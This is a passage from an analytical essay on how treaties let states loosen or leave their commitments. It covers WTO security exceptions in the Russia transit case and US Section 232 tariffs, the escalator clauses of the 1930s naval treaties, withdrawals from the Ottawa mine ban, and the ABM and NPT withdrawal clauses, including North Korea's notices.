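Russia was reluctant to say what the emergency was. It asked the panel a "hypothetical question" about a country whose neighbour had unrest near the border, had lost control of that border, was sending refugees across it and had imposed sanctions. When the panel asked how closely this matched reality, Russia pointed to a report Ukraine had written for the WTO that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in eastern Ukraine.

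In April 2019, the panel rejected Russia's argument that panels cannot review a member's use of Article XXI. It reasoned that the existence of a war or other "emergency in international relations" is a matter of objective fact. It defined such an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they raise military or public order concerns. The panel also reasoned that if Article XXI were entirely self-judging, a member's obligations would depend only on its own will, which would defeat the purpose of a trade agreement.

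Even so, the panel left a good deal to the member.

| Question | Who decides | Result for Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency when the member acted? | The panel | Yes; the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict |
| What essential security interests are at stake? | The member, in good faith | Security of the border; Russia's explanation was "minimally satisfactory" |
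| Could the measures plausibly protect those interests? | The panel | Yes; they restricted traffic across the border in question |
| Were the measures necessary? | The member | The panel did not examine this |

Good faith bars a member from relabeling an ordinary trade interest as a security interest. The member must also explain its security interests well enough to show that they are genuine, and the further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more detail it must give. A measure fails the plausibility test only if it is so remote from the emergency that nobody could believe the member adopted it for its security.

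Russia therefore won the dispute, even though the panel rejected its argument about who decides whether the exception applies. The panel added that in normal times Ukraine would have had a good case that the restrictions broke the transit rules. It also declined to consider who was responsible for the emergency, so Russia could rely on a conflict it had helped to create.

The outcome can also be criticised on the facts. Russia introduced its first 2016 restrictions on the day that Ukraine and the EU began to apply their free trade agreement, and Ukraine saw them as punishment for the agreement. The panel accepted the link but considered it only part of the explanation, because Ukraine's turn towards the EU was related to the wider crisis. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the Political from the Economic*, find obvious economic motives for the restrictions and question whether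 they were plausible as security measures. If they are right, a government can use a real conflict as a pretext for largely unrelated protectionism.

### The steel and aluminium tariffs of 2018

Section 232 of the American Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that the Commerce Department finds to be a threat to national security. Britain and Japan raised concerns about it at GATT in 1968, and Japan objected that the law did not define security. The United States answered that a formal investigation would ensure that it considered each case on its merits. In 1970 it defended the limits it had placed on oil imports under Section 232 against European objections that the limits served the American oil industry.

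In March 2018 President Trump used Section 232 to impose tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium. China, the EU, Canada, Mexico and Turkey retaliated with tariffs on American goods. Several of them argued that the American tariffs were really safeguards, which would have entitled them to suspend equivalent concessions. Norway made a similar argument in its WTO complaint, which the USTR's *Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminum Products* summarises. (The USTR is the United States Trade Representative, the government's trade negotiator.)

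South Korea, Brazil and Argentina instead agreed to quotas in 2018. President Biden kept the tariffs, and Johnson (2022) writes in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings* that Biden used them to extract a deal from the EU under which the lower tariff applied only up to a set quantity. These deals resemble the voluntary export restraints that WTO members banned in 1994, although the new deals were made under threat of a security tariff. The EU, Canada and Mexico dropped their complaints, and India later settled its own.

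China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey continued their cases and won in December 2022. The United States had pointed to a worldwide glut of steel and aluminium, much of it from China. The panel did not accept that this was an emergency in international relations, so Article XXI did not excuse the tariffs. Unlike Russia, the United States failed on the first question in the table, so the panel did not have to consider whether the tariffs were plausible as security measures.

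The United States rejected the rulings the same day. USTR (2022) stated that the United States had held "for over 70 years" that WTO judges could not review issues of national security. This is hard to reconcile with the 1947 vote in its own delegation, or with the dairy case, in which it admitted a violation. *WTO finds US metals import tariffs imposed by Trump were not justified* reports that the United States also said it would keep the tariffs. It then appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no judges, so the rulings are not binding. According to *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, it planned to ask WTO members for an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI instead.

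The countries that had retaliated also lost their cases. In 2023 a panel ruled that China's tariffs on American goods were unlawful because the American tariffs were not safeguards, so China had no right to respond as if they were. WTTL's *WTO Win for US in Steel Spat with China* quotes the American government welcoming the panel's recognition that its tariffs were security measures. But imposing a tariff for security reasons is not enough to satisfy Article XXI, and the 2022 panel had found that the American tariffs did not meet its conditions.

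### Section 232 since 2025

Trump began using Section 232 again within weeks of returning to office. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps* traces the changes up to September 2026. Tariffs on steel and aluminium went to 25 percent in February 2025 and 50 percent in June. In August the government extended them to the metal in finished goods such as motorcycles and lawn mowers. In April 2026 it removed the tariffs from hundreds of products containing little metal, but began to charge them on the full value of the products that remained.

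| Product | Main rate in September 2026 | Lower rates for partners |
|---|---|---|
| Steel and aluminium | 50% | UK 25% |
| Finished goods made largely of steel or aluminium | 25% | UK 15% |
| Semi-finished copper | 50% | 10% if smelted and cast in the United States |
| Cars | 25% | Japan, South Korea and the EU 15%; 100,000 British vehicles 10% |

By then the government had also used Section 232 to raise tariffs on trucks, buses, timber, furniture, pharmaceuticals, semiconductors, polysilicon and drones. In August 2026 it considered adding 14 more kinds of metal goods. *트럼프, 금속 파생 제품까지 관세 확대⋯14개 품목 추가 검토* (설, 2026) lists fire extinguishers, floor safes and brass instruments among them. There is a practical case for covering finished goods, because foreign producers could otherwise avoid the tariff by making their metal into finished goods before shipping it. But the security justification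 is weaker than Sweden's was for shoes, since Sweden could argue that people need shoes in a war.

Some investigations have ended without tariffs. Newsroom America reported in October 2026 that investigations into wind turbines and robotics had led to negotiations instead. The main steel rate was still 50 percent in November, when *Mexico Steel Tariffs Seen Lasting 8+ Months* (Silva Santos, 2026) reported an analyst's forecast that the tariffs would last at least eight more months. The steel tariffs have already lasted longer than the eight years that WTO rules allow for a safeguard.

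Most large trading partners have made deals, but Canada has retaliated with tariffs on US$20 billion of American goods, including 50 percent on steel and aluminium, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Canada's Retaliatory Tariffs Take Effect*. The dispute has since spread beyond security law. In September 2026 the United States used another statute, Section 338, to bring the combined duties on some Canadian aluminium to 100 percent and to ban imports of Canadian wine, beer and large motorcycles. Deals do not rule out new tariffs either. In late November the United States proposed tariffs on the EU, China and others over "excess industrial capacity", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Five takeaways from Trump's new tariffs* (2026).

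The pattern of tariff rates makes the security argument harder to believe. China is the main source of the glut but ships little steel or aluminium directly to the United States. In 2024 the largest foreign supplier of both metals was Canada, a military ally. Britain made a deal and now pays half the standard rate on steel. The United States could argue that imports weaken its steel mills wherever they come from, but that would not explain Britain's lower rate.

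### Two readings of seventy years

From 1948 to 2018 no judge ruled on a member's use of Article XXI, yet few governments used it for plain protectionism. On an optimistic reading, a self-judging exception can work if every member has something to lose from its abuse. The agriculture official who warned Congress in 1951 saw that if the United States could call cheese a security matter, its customers could do the same. Sweden also faced no judicial ruling, but it depended on exports and on the goodwill of the governments that were complaining.

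The pessimistic reading is that restraint lasted only as long as the largest members chose to exercise it. The United States can withstand retaliation better than Sweden could, and many of its partners need its market too much to retaliate for long. Once it had decided that the tariffs were worth imposing, other members' disapproval did not stop it. It then gained from each deal, because partners made concessions to escape part of a tariff that the WTO had found unlawful.

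Both readings fit the record, but each explains a different part of it. Fear of imitation and disapproval probably restrained small and medium-sized countries, and may still do so. That fear also restrained the United States in 1951, when the country was building the trading system and its own officials disliked the dairy limits. By 2018 the American government had lost confidence in the WTO, and it had already learned from the 2002 steel case that the safeguard rules offered its steelmakers little protection.

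A working appeals court might not have made much difference, because the United States had said it would keep the tariffs whatever the panels decided. The WTO could at most have authorised retaliation, and several of the countries most affected had already retaliated without its approval.

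## Loosening limits because of a state outside the treaty

Antidumping duties and security tariffs mostly affect other WTO members, which have made commitments of their own. A state that never joined an arms treaty isn't bound by its limits, but the parties may still find that state too dangerous to ignore. Two naval treaties signed in London in the 1930s had "escalator" clauses that raised the limits when an outsider built more, so the parties could respond without leaving the treaty. These clauses are the closest treaty parallel to a competitor-conditional clause.

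### Article 21 of the 1930 treaty

France and Italy signed the 1930 treaty but could not settle their differences, so they stayed out of Part III, which limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Britain therefore had fixed limits on these ships while two Mediterranean navies had none. According to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), Britain, the United States and Japan added Article 21 as an afterthought, mainly for this reason. It allowed a party that considered its security affected by an outsider's new ships to exceed its limits without the other two's consent, but the party had to tell them which categories it would increase, by how much and why. The other two then had to consult each other promptly, and could increase the same categories proportionately.

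The other two parties could also build more, whether or not the outsider threatened them. If Britain built more ships in response to Italian submarines, Japan could add ships in the Pacific. The clause therefore preserved the ratio between the three navies, which their governments had struggled to negotiate, but let the total rise.

### Britain's old destroyers

Most British destroyers dated from 1917–19 and were wearing out at the same time. In May 1936, Lord Stanley of the Admiralty estimated in Parliament that the 150,000-ton limit would leave Britain and the dominions with 117 destroyers at the end of the year, 43 of them more than 12 years old (Hansard, 1936). Another 40,000 tons would let them keep 37 more, all old.

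Britain had settled on this figure months earlier. In February, Norman Davis, who led the American delegation in London, reported that the British intended to use the escalator clause to keep 40,000 tons of destroyers (*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, 1936). When Winston Churchill pressed Stanley to admit that notification was enough, Stanley said that it might be, but that the government preferred an agreement.

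Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, wrote in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)* that the United States appreciated Britain's friendly approach but wanted it to formally invoke Article 21, and reserved the right to keep a proportionate number of destroyers itself. Britain gave notice on 15 July, as the Hokitika Guardian's *Naval Strength* (1936) reported. The New Zealand Herald defended the decision by citing more than 70 submarines that European countries had started or planned, and an emergency in the Mediterranean. The threat was real, although Britain would have been short of modern destroyers even without it.

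The other two parties responded within two months.

| Party | Destroyer limit (tons) | Extra tonnage claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 150,000 | 40,000 of destroyers |
| United States | 150,000 | 40,000 of destroyers |
| Japan | 105,500 | 11,059 of destroyers and 15,598 of submarines |

Britain's increase was 26.7 percent of its limit, which entitled Japan to about 28,000 tons. Papers Past's *Naval Treaty*, a newspaper report from that September, explains that Japan did not have enough old destroyers to make up the total, so it added submarines. But Article 21 allowed a matching increase only in the category Britain had named. The submarines also came to 30 percent of Japan's submarine limit, and Papers Past's *Japanese Navy* pointed out that Britain had no surplus submarines to keep in response.

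A British Foreign Office official told the American ambassador that the practical consequences did not seem very alarming, according to *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*. The United States cared more about procedure and suggested that Japan invoke Article 21 in its own right. Japan agreed to do so in December, citing only its defence needs in "the present international situation". The *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*, both of the State Department, records the American reply that Japan was "the sole judge" of whether its security required the submarines, provided that it used the article. Nobody insisted that Japan name the state outside the treaty whose ships had caused the problem.

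The New Zealand Herald had already complained that a legitimate safeguard had become "an instrument of disquiet" that spread a Mediterranean problem to the Pacific. It suspected that the American and Japanese increases had more to do with each other than with Europe. That is probably right, but the stakes were low. The limits applied to the tonnage each navy had on 31 December 1936, the day the treaty expired, so all three governments mostly avoided scrapping old ships that they could have kept freely a day later.

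### The gun limit in the 1936 treaty

Japan withdrew in January 1936 from the conference meant to produce a replacement treaty. The United States, France, Britain and several dominions signed a new treaty in March. Davis told the Senate, in the *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), that the treaty regrettably lacked the signatures of Japan and Italy and a limit on total tonnage.

The remaining limits applied to the size and guns of each ship. The treaty text (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*) capped battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at a calibre of 14 inches. The parties also had to tell each other their building plans every year and give details of each ship at least four months before starting it.

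The gun limit had its own escalator clause, which would raise it from 14 inches to 16 if any party to the Washington naval treaty of 1922 had not agreed to the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. Japan did not agree, so the limit rose without any government having to assess a threat, give reasons or wait.

This clause was clear, but it put a party that built early to the stricter limit at a disadvantage. Britain started the first two battleships of its King George V class on 1 January 1937 with 14-inch guns, and kept them to avoid delay. The United States was further behind and could switch its next battleships to 16-inch guns. The limit of 35,000 tons still applied to both countries.

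### The battleship limit in 1938

To raise that limit, a party had to use Article 25, which was stricter than Article 21 of the old treaty. It applied if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the limits. A party that considered it necessary for its security to exceed them too had to tell the others exactly what it proposed and why. All the parties then had to consult and try to keep the departures to a minimum. Three months after the first notice, each was free to depart from the limits unless they had agreed otherwise.

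As with the security exception in GATT, a party could judge for itself what its security required, but whether the triggering event had occurred was a question of fact. In early 1938 the parties could not prove that it had. Time reported that they had heard of Japanese battleships of 46,000 tons. According to a chronology on ibiblio, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan about its plans on 5 February, citing "persistent and cumulative reports". They set a deadline, and Japan refused to disclose anything.

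Hull admitted on 8 March, in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938), that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that any state outside the treaty had exceeded the limits, so using Article 25 was "open to serious objection". But he argued that Japan's refusal to provide information itself affected American security. Britain and the United States gave notice at the end of the month.

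Their suspicion was correct. Japan had started building the battleship Yamato in November 1937 and its sister ship, Musashi, in March 1938. Each displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, so the reports that alarmed the treaty powers had greatly underestimated them. According to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, Japan nevertheless warned that it would have to build bigger ships if others exceeded 35,000 tons.

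Japan's silence was still weak evidence that it was exceeding the limits. Japan said that a country with an inferior navy needs secrecy, which would be just as true of a weak navy that was keeping to the limits. The parties treated the refusal to answer as meeting the trigger and were right about Japan, but the same reasoning could have led them to raise their limits because of a harmless state.

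They also disagreed about how far to loosen the limit. Papers Past's *Naval Force* reported that France would not exceed it unless another European power did. The United States at first wanted no upper limit, whereas the Waikato Times' *Strength of Navies* (1938) reported that Britain did not want to go above 42,500 tons. Hull later wrote, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, that 45,000 tons was the lowest limit the United States could accept.

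On 30 June the three governments signed a protocol that set the limit at 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. According to Hansard (1938), Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that the figure was higher than Britain had wanted. He said Britain would build nothing over 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European navies would do the same. Germany signed a parallel protocol with Britain that day. The Timaru Herald's *Naval Policy* (1938) reported that the Soviet Union followed in July, and UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) lists Italy's accession in December. By the end of the year, Japan was the only major naval power that had not accepted the new limit.

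### Did the clauses feed the race?

The battleship clauses mostly followed decisions that governments had already made. Japan began designing the Yamato class in 1934, two years before the treaty. According to Navy General Board, a naval history website, Britain approved a schedule of ten new battleships in January 1936, two months before it signed. The United States did not start the Iowa class, its first ships to use the full 45,000 tons, until 1940.

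If anything, the clauses slowed the parties down. Japan had been building Yamato for almost eight months by the time the others were free to respond with larger ships. An outsider that can hide its work will usually get a similar head start if the limits rise only after it acts.

The prospect of larger foreign ships did not deter Japan either. It had made clear in 1930 that it would not accept the London limits beyond 1936. Its planners also expected the United States to have trouble matching Yamato, because American battleships had to be narrow enough for the Panama Canal. The escalator could deter only a country that wanted other countries to stay within their limits, and Japan was counting on outbuilding them ship for ship.

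Historians differ on what went wrong with naval limitation. Navy General Board emphasises cheating. Accusing another government of cheating was a grave diplomatic step that required solid evidence, which the democracies lacked, so they used the escalator clause to hedge. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, gives more weight to rivalry between Britain and the United States, with the threats from Japan and Germany coming later. The quarrel over 45,000 tons fits Hall's account, since Britain and the United States disagreed even when they faced the same state outside the treaty.

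Another dispute is over whether the treaties left the United States too weak against Japan. Most American naval officers thought the 1930 limits endangered the country, but those limits allowed the United States to expand its fleet considerably, and for several years Congress did not pay for the ships. A limit does little to constrain a country that has not reached it, so an escalator clause on such a limit makes little difference.

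### Leaving the mine ban because of Russia

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 has no clause that lets parties loosen its limits because of a state outside the treaty. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use these weapons, and they cannot attach reservations (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). A country that wants even a small stock for use in war has to leave the treaty.

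Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, in 2025 and 2026 because of Russia. Russia never joined the treaty, and the five states knew this when they became parties. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2025) dates most of their ratifications and accessions to between 2003 and 2012, and their doubts about the treaty to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia has used anti-personnel mines widely in that war.

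The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended withdrawing from the Ottawa mine ban treaty in March 2025, and Finland's prime minister announced a plan to do the same in April. Finland cited its defence needs and the worsening security situation in Europe, according to StratPost's *Finland Exits Ottawa Anti-Landmines Treaty*. Lithuania's defence minister spoke of strengthening deterrence and defence, according to China Daily's *Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania officially withdraw from mine ban treaty* (2025). A withdrawing party must explain its reasons in full, but no other party has to accept them, so none of the five had to show that Russia threatened it.

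Withdrawal takes effect six months after a country gives notice. If the country is in an armed conflict at that point, it remains bound until the conflict ends. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), the Baltic states gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Their withdrawals took effect on 27 December, 10 January and 20 February respectively.

This rule stops a government from dropping the ban when it is most tempted to use mines. But it also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave early. If Finland had waited for an attack, it would have remained bound for the whole war. The five countries therefore had to give up the ban in peacetime, based on a forecast of an attack that might never come.

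Ukraine was already at war and could not leave. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the mine ban treaty, relying on the Vienna Convention. The other parties rejected this in December, concluding that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" (quoted in Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). The 1936 naval treaty, by contrast, let a party at war suspend any of its obligations if it considered that its naval defence required this. The parties were to agree after the war on when to resume them.

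### Norway's decision and the objections

Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty. In the Government of Norway's *Statement by Foreign Minister Eide on Finland considering withdrawal* (2025), Espen Barth Eide regretted Finland's plan to withdraw. He argued that mines often strike indiscriminately and cause suffering for decades after a war, and that the way a war is fought affects the peace that follows.

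Norway's choice shows that Russia's conduct did not by itself determine what governments decided. They also had to judge how useful mines would be and how much harm the mines would do to their own people. The comparison is limited because Norway's border with Russia is short and in the far north, whereas Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long.

Nobody seriously disputed the right of the five states to withdraw. At their December 2025 meeting, the remaining parties expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this response was too weak. Austria regretted the withdrawals but acknowledged the "particular security situation" of the five. *UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk Gravely Alarmed By Steps To Withdraw* (Türk, 2025) warned of the danger to civilians. This disapproval was the main penalty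 for leaving, and none of the five states changed its decision because of it.

Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making mines. LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025) cites a report that Lithuania and Finland wanted to supply Ukraine as well as themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. The withdrawals cannot explain that figure, because the first took effect only four days before the year ended. Global Rift put the number of remaining parties at 162 in December 2026.

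### Raising a limit and leaving compared

The two naval clauses and the mine ban's withdrawal clause gave governments different ways to respond to an outsider.

| Feature | London, 1930, Article 21 | London, 1936, Article 25 | Ottawa withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An outsider's new construction affects a party's security | An outsider authorises, builds or acquires a ship over the limits | None |
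| Who judges | The party | The party judges what its security requires; no court checks the facts | The party |
| Wait | None | Three months, with consultation | Six months, or until the end of an armed conflict |
| Effect on the others | They may increase in proportion | They may depart too, unless they agree on a new limit | They remain bound |
| What the party still owes | The higher limit and all its other duties | Any new limit, and information about its ships | Nothing under the convention |

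Raising a limit in steps preserves more of the agreement than withdrawal does. After Britain and the United States invoked Article 25, they still had a limit on battleships, exchanged information and had a reason to negotiate the new figure. A government that withdraws is no longer bound by a limit or required to exchange information. Governments can also respond to outside states by withdrawing. The United States cited threats from third countries when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and China's missiles figured in its decision to leave the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces.

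When one member of a treaty raises its limit, others can follow more easily than when one withdraws. Britain's notice of an increase in 1936 gave the United States and Japan a right to more ships, and both used it within weeks. Finland's withdrawal from the mine ban gave Norway no right to lay mines, and any government that wanted to follow Finland had to defend its decision at home and give six months' notice.

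Loosening also works better for numerical limits than for complete bans. A limit of 35,000 tons can rise to 45,000 and still restrain the parties, but even a slight loosening turns a complete ban into a different kind of rule. The campaigners behind the Ottawa Convention wanted a ban without exceptions because earlier talks had produced only modest restrictions on mines. An escalator clause might have kept the five countries in the treaty, but it would have let them, and perhaps others, lay mines while remaining members.

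## Withdrawal for supreme interests from the ABM Treaty and the NPT

The five states that left the mine ban had to explain why, but the convention did not limit which reasons were acceptable. Most nuclear arms treaties do, in a supreme interests clause. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003, though its withdrawal may not be legally valid. In late 2026, Iran was threatening to do the same.

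### The formula of 1963

The wording comes from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. American negotiators wanted a written right to leave, mainly because China was working on a bomb and was not going to sign. A 1962 American and British draft named specific grounds for withdrawal, including nuclear tests by a country outside the treaty. Soviet negotiators objected that every sovereign state could leave a treaty anyway. The two sides settled on a general clause that gives each party the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty".

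China tested its first bomb in October 1964, which was the event the Americans had worried about. None of the three withdrew.

Later treaties reused the clause with small changes.

| Treaty | Notice period | Who receives the notice | Must the party give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963, Article IV | Three months | All other parties | No |
| NPT, 1968, Article X | Three months | All other parties and the UN Security Council | Yes |
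| ABM Treaty, 1972, Article XV | Six months | The other party | Yes |

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses the same formula in its exit clause, which no party has ever used. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also contains it, and the United States left that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

As written, the clause is fairly demanding. The events must be extraordinary and related to the treaty's subject matter, so a banking crisis or a fishing dispute would not qualify. They must also "have jeopardized" the party's supreme interests, so a predicted threat should not be enough.

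But a party may leave "if it decides" that these conditions are met, so the clause is at least largely self-judging. A lawyer could argue, as the WTO panel did about emergencies in the Russian transit case, that a party to the NPT cannot simply declare an event to be related to nuclear weapons. Nobody has the job of ruling on that argument, however, because neither the NPT nor the ABM Treaty set up a court. WTO members, by contrast, accept the decisions of panels, at least in principle.

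The departing party has to state which events it regards as having jeopardized its interests, but it does not have to prove that they happened or that leaving would help. The other parties can dispute the reasons, bargain or prepare for the consequences, but they cannot veto the withdrawal.

Under the NPT they can also turn to the Security Council, which can impose binding duties on a state that threatens international peace, whether or not that state belongs to the treaty. George Bunn, who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States, and the lawyer John Rhinelander argued in 2005 that this is why the drafters required notice to the Council, and that the right to withdraw is therefore not unconditional. The Council can respond to a withdrawal, but only if none of its five permanent members vetoes the response.

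### Why the superpowers limited missile defence

The ABM Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each for shooting down long-range missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each site. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The treaty also banned nationwide missile defences and the development of systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles.

Nuclear deterrence gives states a reason to limit missile defences, even though these can only destroy other weapons. If each side can still destroy the other after a surprise attack, neither gains by attacking first. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the missiles the victim has left, which would weaken this deterrent.

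Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, a surprise attack would destroy nine in ten of the victim's warheads, and one side can intercept 80. Its defence is nearly useless if the other side attacks first, because 920 warheads get through. But if it attacks first, only 100 warheads survive to strike back, and the defence cuts those to 20. The other side now has reason to fear an attack, and may decide to launch its missiles at the first warning or to build more warheads. To be sure of landing 100 again, it needs 180 to survive, which means building 800 more if a surprise attack would still destroy nine in ten.

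Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, stated on his government's behalf in May 1972 that if the two countries did not agree on more complete limits on offensive weapons within five years, American supreme interests could be jeopardized, and that this would be a basis for withdrawing from the ABM Treaty. The two countries did not sign such an agreement until 1979. The United States never ratified it but stayed in the ABM Treaty, so missing Smith's deadline did not automatically lead to withdrawal.

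Some Americans never accepted the reasoning behind the treaty. President Reagan, who announced a large research programme on missile defence in 1983, thought it wrong to rely for safety on the threat of mass killing. A different objection gained force after the Cold War. North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan in August 1998. A limited defence might stop a handful of missiles from such a country while hardly affecting Russia's thousands, but the treaty banned any nationwide defence. Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush both tried and failed to persuade Russia to amend it.

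### The American exit in 2001–02

On 13 December 2001, three months after the attacks of 11 September, the United States gave six months' notice of its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. In its diplomatic note, it stated that states and "non-state entities" had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some had shown they were willing to use them against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. It did not accuse Russia of anything. Bush described the treaty as a relic of a hostile relationship that no longer existed, and spoke of terrorists and "rogue states".

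These reasons only partly met the clause's requirement of extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty. Missile programmes in third countries were related to that subject, but the threat from them was partly a forecast, since North Korea had not yet shown that it could hit the American mainland. The September 11 attacks were extraordinary but did not involve missiles. Russia did not contest the notice on any of these grounds. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

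In the main legal challenge to the withdrawal, thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued Bush, arguing that a president could not end a treaty without Congress. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and a federal judge dismissed the case that December without deciding whether they were right.

### Did leaving do any harm?

Russia responded the next day by declaring that it was no longer bound by START II. That 1993 treaty would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 strategic warheads and banned land-based missiles that carry more than one warhead. Such missiles make a surprise attack more tempting, because one incoming warhead can destroy several. When Russia's parliament approved START II in 2000, it tied the treaty to the ABM Treaty remaining in force.

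The loss was smaller than it sounds. START II had never come into force, because the US Senate had not approved some related agreements. Three weeks before the American exit, the two presidents had also signed a replacement, the Moscow Treaty of May 2002. Each side promised to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. But the Moscow Treaty had no inspections of its own and did not restrict missiles with several warheads. It was also easier to leave, because a party had only to give three months' notice, without citing extraordinary events, supreme interests or any other reason.

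People who think the withdrawal did little harm can point to the following decade. Relations with Russia survived, and both arsenals shrank. In 2010 the two countries signed New START, which limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections. American missile defenses also stayed small. By the end of 2017 they had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to protect the country from a Russian attack or, on any reasonable estimate, even a Russian counterattack.

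The argument that the harm from the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty came late rests largely on a speech Putin gave on 1 March 2018. He presented a new heavy missile, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-powered underwater drone and a glider that manoeuvres at many times the speed of sound, and described them as a response to the withdrawal and to the missile defences that followed. He complained that for years "nobody wanted to listen to us". Several of these weapons take routes that American interceptors do not cover, so his explanation makes at least technical sense.

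This explanation also suits Putin because it blames Washington for Russia's new weapons. Work on the glider goes back to Soviet research in the 1980s, when the ABM Treaty was in force and Moscow was worried about Reagan's programme. Russia also had to replace its ageing Soviet missiles anyway. It would probably have built some of these systems even if the United States had stayed in the treaty.

Still, the second view is more convincing about the direction of the effect, if not its size. Military planners have to think about the shield an opponent could build in twenty years, and after 2002 no treaty limited it. When President Obama offered in 2013 to cut deployed warheads by up to a third, Russia cited missile defence as one reason for its lack of interest. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield for the whole United States, later named Golden Dome, meant to stop attacks by "peer"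 powers as well as by small ones. Russian officials had predicted for years that a defence aimed at North Korea would grow into something like this. A new strategic weapon takes ten years or more to develop, so nobody could have measured the harm from leaving the treaty by looking at Russia in 2003.

### North Korea's first notice

The NPT recognises five of its members as nuclear powers. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they may develop nuclear energy. A state's inspection agreement normally lasts only while the state belongs to the NPT, so withdrawing from the treaty also ends the inspections.

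North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. They soon found that it had probably produced more plutonium than it had declared, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. On 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing military exercises by the United States and South Korea and accusing the IAEA of acting on behalf of the United States.

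Russia, Britain and the United States, which hold the official copies of the NPT, publicly questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter. Their doubt was reasonable, since the exercises were an annual event and an inspection under the treaty can hardly be a reason for leaving it. But the three governments did not declare the notice invalid. In May the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

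American and North Korean officials began talks in New York on 2 June. On 11 June, one day before its withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea announced that it was suspending the withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary". It then claimed a special status, neither fully inside nor outside the treaty, and used this to restrict the inspectors. The IAEA did not accept this claim.

After another crisis in 1994, in which the United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea froze its plutonium programme and agreed to remain a party to the NPT. In exchange, an international consortium was to build two reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready. North Korea did not have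 to satisfy the inspectors about its past nuclear activities until it was due to receive the key parts of the reactors.

The freeze held for eight years, during which North Korea produced no plutonium at Yongbyon. But the agreement did not stop it from secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, the other way to make bomb material. American officials confronted North Korea over this in October 2002. The oil shipments stopped, and by the end of the year North Korea had expelled the inspectors and begun to restart the reactor.

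### One day of notice

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. It claimed that it had already served all but one day of the three months' notice in 1993, before suspending its withdrawal. It now cited the hostility of the United States, which had named it as part of an "axis of evil" and, North Korea claimed, was planning a preventive attack.

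The first argument against this is that the treaty has no provision for pausing a notice. Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, a state can revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect. If the June 1993 announcement amounted to a revocation, North Korea had to give every party and the Security Council a new notice in 2003, with a new statement of reasons, and wait another three months. The purpose of the notice period supports this reading, since one day gives the other parties no time to respond to new circumstances.

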